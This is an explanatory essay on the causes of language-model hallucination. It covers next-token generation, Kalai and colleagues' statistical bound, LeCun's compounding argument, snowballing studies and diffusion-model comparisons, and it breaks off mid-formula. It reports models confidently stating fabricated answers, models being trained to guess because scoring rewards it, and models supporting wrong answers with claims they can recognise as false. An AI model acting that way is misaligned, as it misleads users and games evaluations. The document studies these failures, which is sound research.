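# Whether next-token prediction and preference tuning make language models produce plausible but wrong answers

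## What a language model does when it does not know, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then tune it to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a careful person would say "I don't know", the models often give an answer that is specific, plausible and false. Researchers agree that this happens, and call it hallucination, but they disagree about what causes it.

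In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 said the letters can mean different things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials don't match. DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues had in mind the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for people who work in film and high-end television. None of the chatbots said it was unsure or asked where the questioner had come across the letters.

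### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The textbook example in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) is the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. This is autoregressive generation: one token at a time, each chosen in the light of all the earlier ones. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

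p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A separate setting determines how the program picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after sharpening or flattening them with a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58. In a caricature from University of Washington lecture slides, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while sampling from the full distribution produces "accordion Tuesday gravel".

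This procedure always produces some token, because the probabilities add up to one. "I don't know" is a possible answer, but it is a string of tokens chosen in the same way as any other. A model that does not know what PGGB means can still predict what an expansion of it would look like: four capitalised words with the right initials, probably the name of a company or a technical term. Whether it writes "Perfect Guard Group Buy" or says that it does not know depends largely on how training has changed the probabilities.

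### How training sets the probabilities

Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that each token gets a high probability given the tokens before it. This is called next-token prediction. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The result is a base model, whose output seems odd to anyone used to chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then drifts into text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later tuning, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

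Supervised fine-tuning is the first part of that conversion. It keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example questions with good answers, which the model learns to imitate.

In preference tuning, people compare two or more whole answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. In the classic method, the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". On factual questions, for example, a person who can't check an answer can still prefer it for how it sounds.

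Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of human preferences to judge the model's output. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, and it receives a reward if the program confirms that the final answer is correct. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and this kind of reinforcement learning. A tuned model is one that has been through post-training.

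Few developers publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the institute's 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of next-token prediction, most of it on an initial 5.5 trillion tokens, and about nine days of post-training. The team also included instruction data and worked reasoning in the last part of the base model's training data to prepare it for post-training. A recent "base model" may therefore already have been trained on a fair amount of chatbot-style text, which complicates comparisons of models before and after tuning.

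### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

Liu, Gangal and colleagues, in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), trace the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Suppose a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, though a trivia researcher would not. Liu and colleagues propose that test designers state the "reference world" against which they judge claims and the rule for settling conflicts between sources.

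For questions like what PGGB stands for, answers are checked against the real world, and the model has only its parameters to draw on. A hallucination in this sense is a plausible, specific, false statement that the model presents as known. The last condition matters because "Possibly a trade body, but I'm guessing" is a different claim from "PGGB most commonly stands for...", and Liu and colleagues also want tests to distinguish the two.

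A language model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Its error rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly, so it can lower that rate by learning more or by abstaining more often. But a model can abstain too often. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans counted "No comment" as a truthful answer. They noted that a model that always said this would be perfectly truthful, so they also scored informativeness.

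A language model is calibrated if its probabilities, stated or implicit in its output, match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and assigns each answer a 70 per cent probability of being right. It is calibrated at that level if 140 answers are right, and overconfident if only 100 are. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast.

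A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If it gives 200 answers at 70 per cent confidence and 140 are right, it is calibrated, but the other 60 are wrong. If it states all 200 without qualification, the reader gets 60 hallucinations with no warning that they may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly, attaches 0 per cent confidence to each answer, and so has no calibration error. Calibration does provide a basis for abstaining. A model whose 70 per cent confidence matches its accuracy can hold back when the stakes call for more certainty, if it has been taught to.

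### Ignorance, imitation and failed recall

Some of a language model's false answers come from what people write rather than from ignorance. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some humans get wrong because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models in that 2021 study were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at reproducing what people write.

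*HALoGEN* (Ravichander et al., 2025) searched for models' false answers in their training data, or in public substitutes where the real data were secret. When models wrote code that called for non-existent software packages, the invented names often appeared in the data, including 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. Many of these names were harmless in their original setting, such as the name of a file inside someone's own project. The paper also examined cases where OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B had described famous meetings between people whose lifetimes never overlapped. The two people's names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models appear to have invented these meetings.

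In other cases the model gives a wrong answer even though it is able to give the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the wording around the question. Between 4 and 24 per cent of the answers became wrong. This happened even when the new wording only asked for factual precision. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but then called it a pentagon. Adding a line that demanded factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of these errors, but at most about 3 per cent of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

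These were small models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues ran a related test on much stronger ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, to see whether it could supply the fact. Then they asked plain questions about the fact, in two wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when given the passage, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them when they answered the questions without first reasoning step by step. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

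Calderon and colleagues use a strict test, counting a fact as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions. They also draw on Wikipedia, which is about the best-covered source there is, so their results may not apply to a birthday that appears once, in a local obituary. Still, a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge was missing, and the three wrong expansions of PGGB don't show which kind of failure they were. Asking the same question repeatedly gives a little more evidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. The natural explanation is that it lacked the correct date, since a copied error would more likely have been the same each time.

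The dispute is mostly about cases where the model never learned a fact or fails to recall it. In those cases, "I don't know" would be the right answer, or at least a better one. A model that repeats a popular superstition, by contrast, may have no sign of doubt to act on.

### What "structural" and "artefact" mean

People who call hallucination structural can mean three different things. One is that hallucination comes from generating text token by token. If so, a model trained on the same text that produced its answers another way, perhaps by drafting a whole answer and then revising it, should hallucinate less.

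People who blame next-token prediction for wrong answers may mean that the errors come from fitting the distribution of text. In that case, the order in which a model writes words makes no difference. Kalai and colleagues treat a model only as a probability distribution over whole texts when they prove a lower bound on the errors of base models, so their result would apply equally to a system that wrote every word at once.

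Or they may mean a limit on anything that answers questions, because some facts are unavailable and some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a version of this argument from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which defines hallucination within a "formal world" of computable functions. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain.

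A training artefact, by contrast, is behaviour that different data, rewards or scoring would remove without any change to the architecture. The two categories overlap because next-token prediction on web text is itself a training choice. Whether an error is structural or an artefact therefore depends on what is held fixed. If next-token prediction makes base models err, and later training can teach the same network to abstain, then the errors are structural for the base model and an artefact in the finished chatbot.

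### Four views and three questions

The main positions are these:

- Generating text one token at a time forces models to make things up, because each token commits them to a course they cannot take back.
- Learning the statistics of text makes base models err on facts that follow no pattern and that the training data rarely mention.
- No language model can avoid false answers altogether, however it is built or trained.
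- Tuning and scoring teach models to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention earns nothing.

The competing explanations differ on three questions, all of which experiments can test. The first is whether models carry a usable signal of what they do not know. If they don't, no reward scheme can teach them to abstain in the right places, but if they do, confident guessing looks more like a behaviour that training could change. The second is whether tuned models make things up more often than the base models they come from, as they should if tuning is the main cause. The third is whether models stop guessing when wrong answers are penalised. They should if scoring is the cause, whereas a fault in token-by-token generation should persist however answers are scored.

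It is possible to hold more than one of these four views. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), sort the causes into data, training and the moment of generation, and expect them to compound one another. Kalai and colleagues combine two of the views, arguing that pretraining creates the pressure to make things up and that accuracy scoring preserves the behavior through the stages that are supposed to remove it. They conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the fault being fixable, but their theorem about base models could be right even if better scoring changed very little.

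## The view that generating one token at a time forces models to make things up

OpenAI's claim that models can learn to abstain drew a rebuttal within three months. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots, hallucinate because of how they are built. A transformer computes one token after another and, in their view, has no internal mechanism for withholding output. They therefore reject OpenAI's description of a model as guessing when it could have declined.

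Ackermann and Emanuilov also offer an explanation for why the output is false. A transformer, they say, is a "coherence engine" that learns which words appear together in text, so "Socrates" ends up close to "Plato" and "Athens". Where the training text covers a subject densely, continuing the pattern usually produces true sentences. Where coverage is thin, as with the life of an obscure scholar, the model still follows the pattern of a biography but fills it with invented details, which they call "fictional completion". They add that the model can't detect when it has started doing this, because a rare fact and a missing fact both appear inside it as a weak statistical signal.

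A transformer can write "I don't know", so the fact that it must always produce something is little evidence that it has to make things up. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that abstention is "just another token sequence", which a model writes when the context resembles contexts where abstentions appeared in its training data. Even base models abstain. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) gave base models 5,000 answerable questions from Wikipedia, and Llama 3 8B declined to answer 29 per cent of them while Qwen2.5 7B declined 18 per cent.

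So their case rests on the other claim, that nothing inside the network separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. Some evidence goes against this, including findings that a model's internal state before the first token can show whether it will answer or decline.

Transformers are also probably not unusually prone to making things up. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of base models trained on the same text. Each pair had a transformer from the Pythia family and a model from the Mamba family, which does without attention, the transformer's mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens. The largest model of each kind answered 200 hard factual questions. Each got 3 right, and both gave wrong answers to 182 of them. Scores that close to zero could hide a modest difference, but removing attention clearly didn't solve the problem.

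Attention mattered more when the researchers planted a false statement in the prompt. The largest Pythia model repeated it in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba model in 566. Both families generate text left to right, though, so comparing them can't show whether the order matters.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov's experimental evidence comes from a checker they built and described a month earlier in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). A language model drafts an answer, and another program breaks the draft into claims made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Colorado River, traverses, Colorado". The Oracle looks up each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the same three-part form. It also applies some common-sense rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing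 from the graph or breaks a rule, the system outputs "I don't know" instead of the draft.

The researchers wrote 17,726 questions about rivers in the United States and compared five set-ups, though not every set-up was tested on the same number of questions. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 42.0 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 50.1 per cent and the small Gemma 3 4B 16.7 per cent. Fine-tuning Gemma on the facts lowered its score to 8.5 per cent. In a separate run, they fine-tuned it to abstain by replacing wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". It then got 8.6 per cent right, and only 56.7 per cent of its abstentions were appropriate. Giving Gemini relevant passages to read raised its score to 89.5 per cent. The system with the Oracle scored 89.1 per cent. It gave no false answers to questions the graph couldn't support and had a perfect score for appropriate abstention.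 A second test, on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, gave almost the same results.

A perfect abstention score follows more or less from the definitions, because Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate when the graph doesn't support the claim, which is also when the Oracle abstains. The high accuracy comes from looking things up, since retrieval without the Oracle did just as well. The paper also reports practical caveats: each figure comes from a single run, the evaluation assumes that the claim-extracting program makes no mistakes, and a language model supplied about 15 per cent of the attributes in the graph.

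Still, a checker with a good database will block many false statements, and for river lengths it may be sensible to build one. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude from its success that nothing else could work, writing that hallucination persists "even when incentives encourage abstention". But their experiment contained no such incentives. They had one 4-billion-parameter model imitate examples of abstention, and it learned to do so badly. OpenAI proposes rewarding models for abstaining and penalising them for wrong answers, and the experiment did neither. Their description of the 56.7 per cent as barely better than chance is also doubtful, because the chance rate depends on the share of questions that called for abstention, which needn't be half. The November paper is more careful than the December one. It grants that other architectures might work and that training models with rewards for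 truthfulness shows promise.

A more basic problem with using the Oracle as an argument against token-by-token generation is that its language model still writes one token at a time. A checker reviews the model's drafts, and it would catch the same falsehoods if the model had written them in reverse order.

### LeCun's compounding argument

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, has a mathematical argument that is specifically about writing in sequence. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, told the audience that autoregressive language models "are doomed", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* has him repeating it in September 2025. He pictures all possible token sequences as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a small part of the tree. Let e be the probability that any given token takes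 the text out of that part. If the text can never get back in, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, one token in a thousand goes wrong, and an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90 per cent of the time. For 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, this falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000. Better training can reduce e, but unless e reaches zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

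The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent of one another and can't be corrected. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a Stanford-hosted post, points out that this assumption is doubtful. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

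If the average stays at one wrong token per thousand but the wrong tokens come in runs of five, a run starts only once in every 5,000 tokens on average. About 82 per cent of 1,000-token answers then contain no error, compared with 37 per cent if errors occur independently. The answers that do go wrong contain more errors each.

Repair matters even more, because any steady rate of it keeps the probability of a correct answer from falling towards zero. Suppose that after an error each further token has a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of putting the answer right again, perhaps because the model writes "Actually, that can't be correct". With an error rate of 0.001 per token, the probability that the answer is correct then settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 per cent, and stays there however long the answer gets.

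The argument also explains little about short answers, and many hallucinations are short. Each of the three wrong dates that OpenAI's paper reports for Kalai's birthday, such as "03-07", is only a few tokens long. With e at 0.001, a five-token answer would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. A model that gets nearly every obscure birthday wrong must have a very high error rate at the one or two tokens that carry the date, so compounding isn't needed to explain its mistakes. The same is true of the invented expansions of PGGB, which were wrong almost from the first word.

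### Exposure bias and snowballing

In longer answers, does an early mistake make later ones more likely? There is a reason to expect it, which researchers call exposure bias. During pretraining the model predicts each token of a document from the tokens that really came before it. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

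−Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

where the sum runs over every position and every x comes from the training document. When the model generates text, the x's to the right of the bar include tokens it chose itself. After a bad choice it is continuing a text unlike those it trained on, and pretraining gave it no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Krishnamurthy describes hallucination as this kind of drift, into text that is fluent and unsupported.

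It is less clear how much harm this mismatch does. Text can differ from the training data without being false, as a commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out. Sadi and colleagues cite one earlier study that linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation and another in which models partly recovered from errors researchers had inserted. Reinforcement learning should also shrink the mismatch, because it trains a model on its own answers.

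*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that early mistakes cause later ones. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation to support it. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models had therefore made claims they could identify as false to support an answer they had already given, which is the kind of error that critics of token-by-token generation describe.

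But the models had the knowledge to do better on those questions. Sadi and colleagues tried a similar experiment on obscure facts. They took 111 answers in which one of three tuned models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. But substituting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the drop isn't good evidence of snowballing. When the researchers asked the original question on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. The models had lacked the knowledge and elaborated anyway, rather than suppressing correct information to stay consistent.

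Still, errors do tend to follow earlier errors. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. If the previous claim was unsupported, the next was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that mixed supported and unsupported ones, but some of this pattern could still arise because some parts of an answer cover harder material than others.

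Stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Chakrabarti used a larger model to adjust the smaller model's token probabilities after the first fabrication, and unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 per cent. Part of that drop may be due to the larger model's own knowledge rather than to breaking the chain of errors.

The paper's title misleadingly suggests that bigger models are less reliable. On one set of prompts, 75 per cent of the largest model's claims had support, compared with 37 per cent of the smallest's. The relative rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end did get worse with size, from 14 per cent in the smallest model to 153 per cent in the largest. But at the start of an answer, only about 11 per cent of the largest model's claims were unsupported, compared with 63 per cent of the smallest's.

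LeCun was right, then, that a wrong token can cause later errors. But this means the errors are not independent, so his formula, which assumes independent errors, doesn't describe them. The first error also still needs an explanation.

### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models write out a long stretch of working before they give a final answer. They can't delete a token, but they can write that an earlier step was mistaken and leave it out of the final answer, which directly challenges the assumption that errors can't be corrected. Calderon and colleagues found that this working often helps a model recall facts that it can't produce directly. If LeCun's formula held, thousands of extra tokens of working would make the answer worse.

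Snowballing in the 2023 experiments also began with a model answering first and explaining afterwards, whereas a reasoning model does most of its explaining before settling on an answer.

Reasoning does not get rid of the problem. One of the three models that Sadi and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6 27B, reasons before it answers. All 19 of its scored answers contained a further error after the first wrong fact, and substituting the correct fact cut that share to 42 per cent. None of the three models corrected itself in any of the 111 answers. Chakrabarti ran every model with reasoning switched off, so those results don't show whether reasoning helps. Extra reasoning probably helps when the model has learned the answer or can derive it, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned.

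### Any mixture of answers can come out left to right

More generally, writing in order doesn't restrict which answers a model can give, or how often. The chain rule, which gave the product of next-token probabilities for a whole answer, holds for every probability distribution over texts. Suppose an ideal system answers the PGGB question with "I don't know" nine times in ten and "Production Guild of Great Britain" otherwise. A left-to-right model can copy it exactly by giving "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Production" 0.1, then giving each next token of the chosen answer a probability of 1. The same construction works for a system that never writes anything false.

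The next-token probabilities in the chain rule may still be hard to learn and compute. To choose the first token well, a model may have to work out the rest of the answer in advance, with a fixed amount of computation. This might be easier for a network that could draft the whole answer and then revise it. This is the version of the view worth testing, and there are now language models to test it on.

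### Do diffusion language models hallucinate less?

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text. To write, it starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats this until every position is filled. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, and found it competitive with Llama 3 8B.

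In the basic version of masked diffusion, the model can't change a token once it has filled it in. Newer versions can blank out a token and predict it again, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) calls remasking. The overview shows a model filling in an ungrammatical word early and correcting it later, when more of the sentence is filled in.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an example of what this allows. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. An autoregressive model would have to get the answer right in a single token. DiffusionGemma's leading guess at the fourth step was 9, which counts 400 itself. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further down and changed the answer to 8. In other cases the model committed to an answer before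 the reasoning had settled, and then had trouble changing it.

Guo and Tan's study is the closest to a direct test of hallucination. It compared diffusion models with autoregressive ones of similar size, pairing LLaDA with Llama 3 8B and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, whose parameters were used to initialize Dream. The base models answered the 5,000 Wikipedia questions and were then asked to describe 2,000 animals, plants and medicines that don't exist.

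| Base model | How it writes | Declined | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of all questions | Treated an invented name as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Next token | 28.7% | 85.9% | 61% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 21.4% | 95.1% | 75% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next token | 18.1% | 89.1% | 73% | 94.1% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 27.0% | 92.5% | 67% | 98.5% |

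Guo and Tan conclude that diffusion models hallucinate more than left-to-right models. They leave out the questions a model declined, and by that measure both diffusion models look worse. The results are mixed when their figures are used to calculate wrong answers as a share of all questions. LLaDA is still clearly worse than Llama, but Dream gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen because it declined more often. Dream also gave fewer right answers. Neither measure shows the large improvement one would expect if left-to-right writing were the main cause of hallucination.

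The comparison is harder to interpret after post-training. LLaDA2.0-mini, a tuned diffusion model, accepted 39 per cent of the invented names, while Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it was built from, accepted 80 per cent. But nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals opened with the same phrase, "As of now, there is no", and Guo and Tan can't tell whether the model was better at spotting fakes or had learned a habit of refusing. The tuned version of Dream also accepted far fewer names than its counterpart, often because it refused to discuss medicines at all.

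These pairs are not well matched, as Guo and Tan acknowledge. LLaDA and Llama were trained on different text. Dream started from Qwen's parameters, but converting it to a diffusion model required further training, which may have changed its factual knowledge. LLaDA is also an imperfect test of whether writing order matters, because with its usual settings it fills in text mostly from left to right. And Guo and Tan ran both diffusion models without remasking, so neither could change a token after filling it in. An early mistake therefore stayed in place and distorted the text around it, much as in an autoregressive model.

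*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the ability to revise would have helped. The researchers trained LLaDA on small Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has exactly one correct digit. They could identify wrong cells from the model's internal state more reliably than from its confidence. But when they blanked out a wrong cell and had the model fill it in again, it rarely got it right, because the rest of the grid still led it to the same mistake. Sudoku is very different from trivia, but a model that never learned a birthday would be in an even worse position, because it would have no correct answer to revise towards.

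No published study appears to have trained autoregressive and diffusion models of the same size on the same factual text and then compared how often they make things up. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one of each on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, with the same number of training steps and the same hardware. Nearly all the autoregressive model's stories began with the same word, while the diffusion model's were more varied and sometimes ungrammatical. The study measured fluency and variety, and its training data had no facts on which to test the models' accuracy. Repeating the experiment with factual text, and with a diffusion model that can revise its output, would be a much better test of whether the order in which a model writes affects how often it makes things up.

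## The view that learning the statistics of text makes base models err

Left-to-right models and diffusion models both learn to imitate the distribution of their training text. If imitation itself produces false statements, the order in which a model generates text should matter little, which would fit the mixed results for diffusion models.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a first version of this claim for models that write without a prompt. In a September 2025 paper released by OpenAI, they and two colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. *Nature* published a revised version of that paper in April 2026.

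The first paper uses a made-up sentence as an example, about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Software that suggests the next word on a phone should give such a sentence a fairly high probability, because people often post similar ones. But if the software wrote sentences of this kind, nearly all of them would be false, since most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened. To predict text well, a program must give some probability to statements that might be true, and if it writes from those probabilities, many of its statements will be false.

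### Turning a language model into a judge

The proof compares writing with judging. Take all the plausible texts that a model might write in some setting and split them into a valid set, V, and an erroneous set, E. A text belongs in E if it contains at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" belongs in V. Kalai and colleagues write p for the distribution of the training text and p̂ for the model's own distribution. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so p gives E a probability of zero. The model's error rate is the probability that it writes something from E:

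err = p̂(E)

Now suppose the model has to recognise valid texts instead of writing them. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are falsehoods drawn evenly from E. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can attempt it with a simple rule: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts, and reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test texts that this rule gets wrong, then

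err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Let T be the set of texts that the rule accepts. The last term, δ, is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the probability that the model gives to T and the probability that the training distribution gives to it.

Suppose a person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and the training distribution always gives the correct date. A model with no information about the person gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them. It correctly rejects the wrong dates, which make up half the test, but it also rejects the correct date, which makes up the other half, so err_iiv is 0.5. Because the rule accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

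The general proof covers both mistakes the rule can make, one of which is to accept a falsehood. The rule accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes each accepted falsehood more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. Training text makes up half the test, so rejected valid texts make up p(B)/2 of it, and doubling that gives p(B). The probability the model gives B is within δ of p(B). Valid texts in B account for very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to falsehoods. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound.

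### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model that always says "I don't know" never errs, and the bound allows for this through the term δ. Suppose that nine in ten texts about a certain person's birthday give the date and the tenth says that nobody knows it. A model that hasn't learned the date writes "I don't know" 99 per cent of the time and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over all the dates. It accepts only "I don't know", which has a probability of 0.99 under the model and 0.10 in the training text. The difference, 0.89, is δ, and it reduces the bound to almost zero.

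Pretraining pushes a model away from this behaviour. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x. Imagine a dial, s, that multiplies the model's probability for every text in T by s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At s = 1, where the dial changes nothing, the slope of the cross-entropy is

dL/ds = p̂(T) − p(T)

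whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small turn of the dial improves the model's predictions, so training hasn't finished. In the example the slope is positive, and the loss falls as the dial turns down, until the model says "I don't know" only 10 per cent of the time. It then gives a wrong date in about 90 per cent of its answers.

Putting examples of "I don't know" into the training text doesn't by itself prevent wrong answers, because the model learns to abstain as often as the writers did, and the writers usually knew the answer. The model probably also gets its confident tone from them, since someone who writes an obituary states the date of birth without hedging.

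The condition that δ be small is weak, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. The condition should hold, at least roughly, for any network flexible enough to reproduce the dial's effect. Base models often do well on calibration tests, although the best-known results come from multiple-choice questions rather than free writing. The argument has a gap because the cross-entropy in the formula is an average over the whole distribution of text, but a developer can only reduce it on a finite sample.

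### The singleton theorem

So far the bound only relates one error rate to another. To get a number, Kalai and colleagues consider what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays are roughly like this, since knowing one stranger's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Country capitals are arbitrary too, but they appear in the training text so often that models rarely get them wrong.

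If the training data never gave the answer to a question, the model's probabilities can't depend on what that answer is. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues use this in their proof to treat the correct answer as if it were drawn after training ended. The acceptance rule is then right half the time on average, so twice the contribution of these questions to its overall error rate equals how often they come up.

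That frequency is the missing mass, the probability that the next fact is not in the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Forty famous people have 20 statements each, and another 200 people have one each. If we remove a statement at random, the chance that the other 999 don't mention the same person is 200 in 1,000, because 200 of the statements are about people mentioned only once. The chance that a new statement is about somebody missing from the data should therefore also be about 20 per cent. This share, 200 out of 1,000, is the singleton rate, or sr.

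The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people, so it differs from the 83 per cent of people (200 of 240) who appear only once in this example. The theorem does not imply that the model gets those 200 people wrong, since it could memorise them all. The one-off statements matter because their number helps estimate how many other people the data missed.

With probability at least 99 per cent, any model trained on N examples of this kind has

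err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

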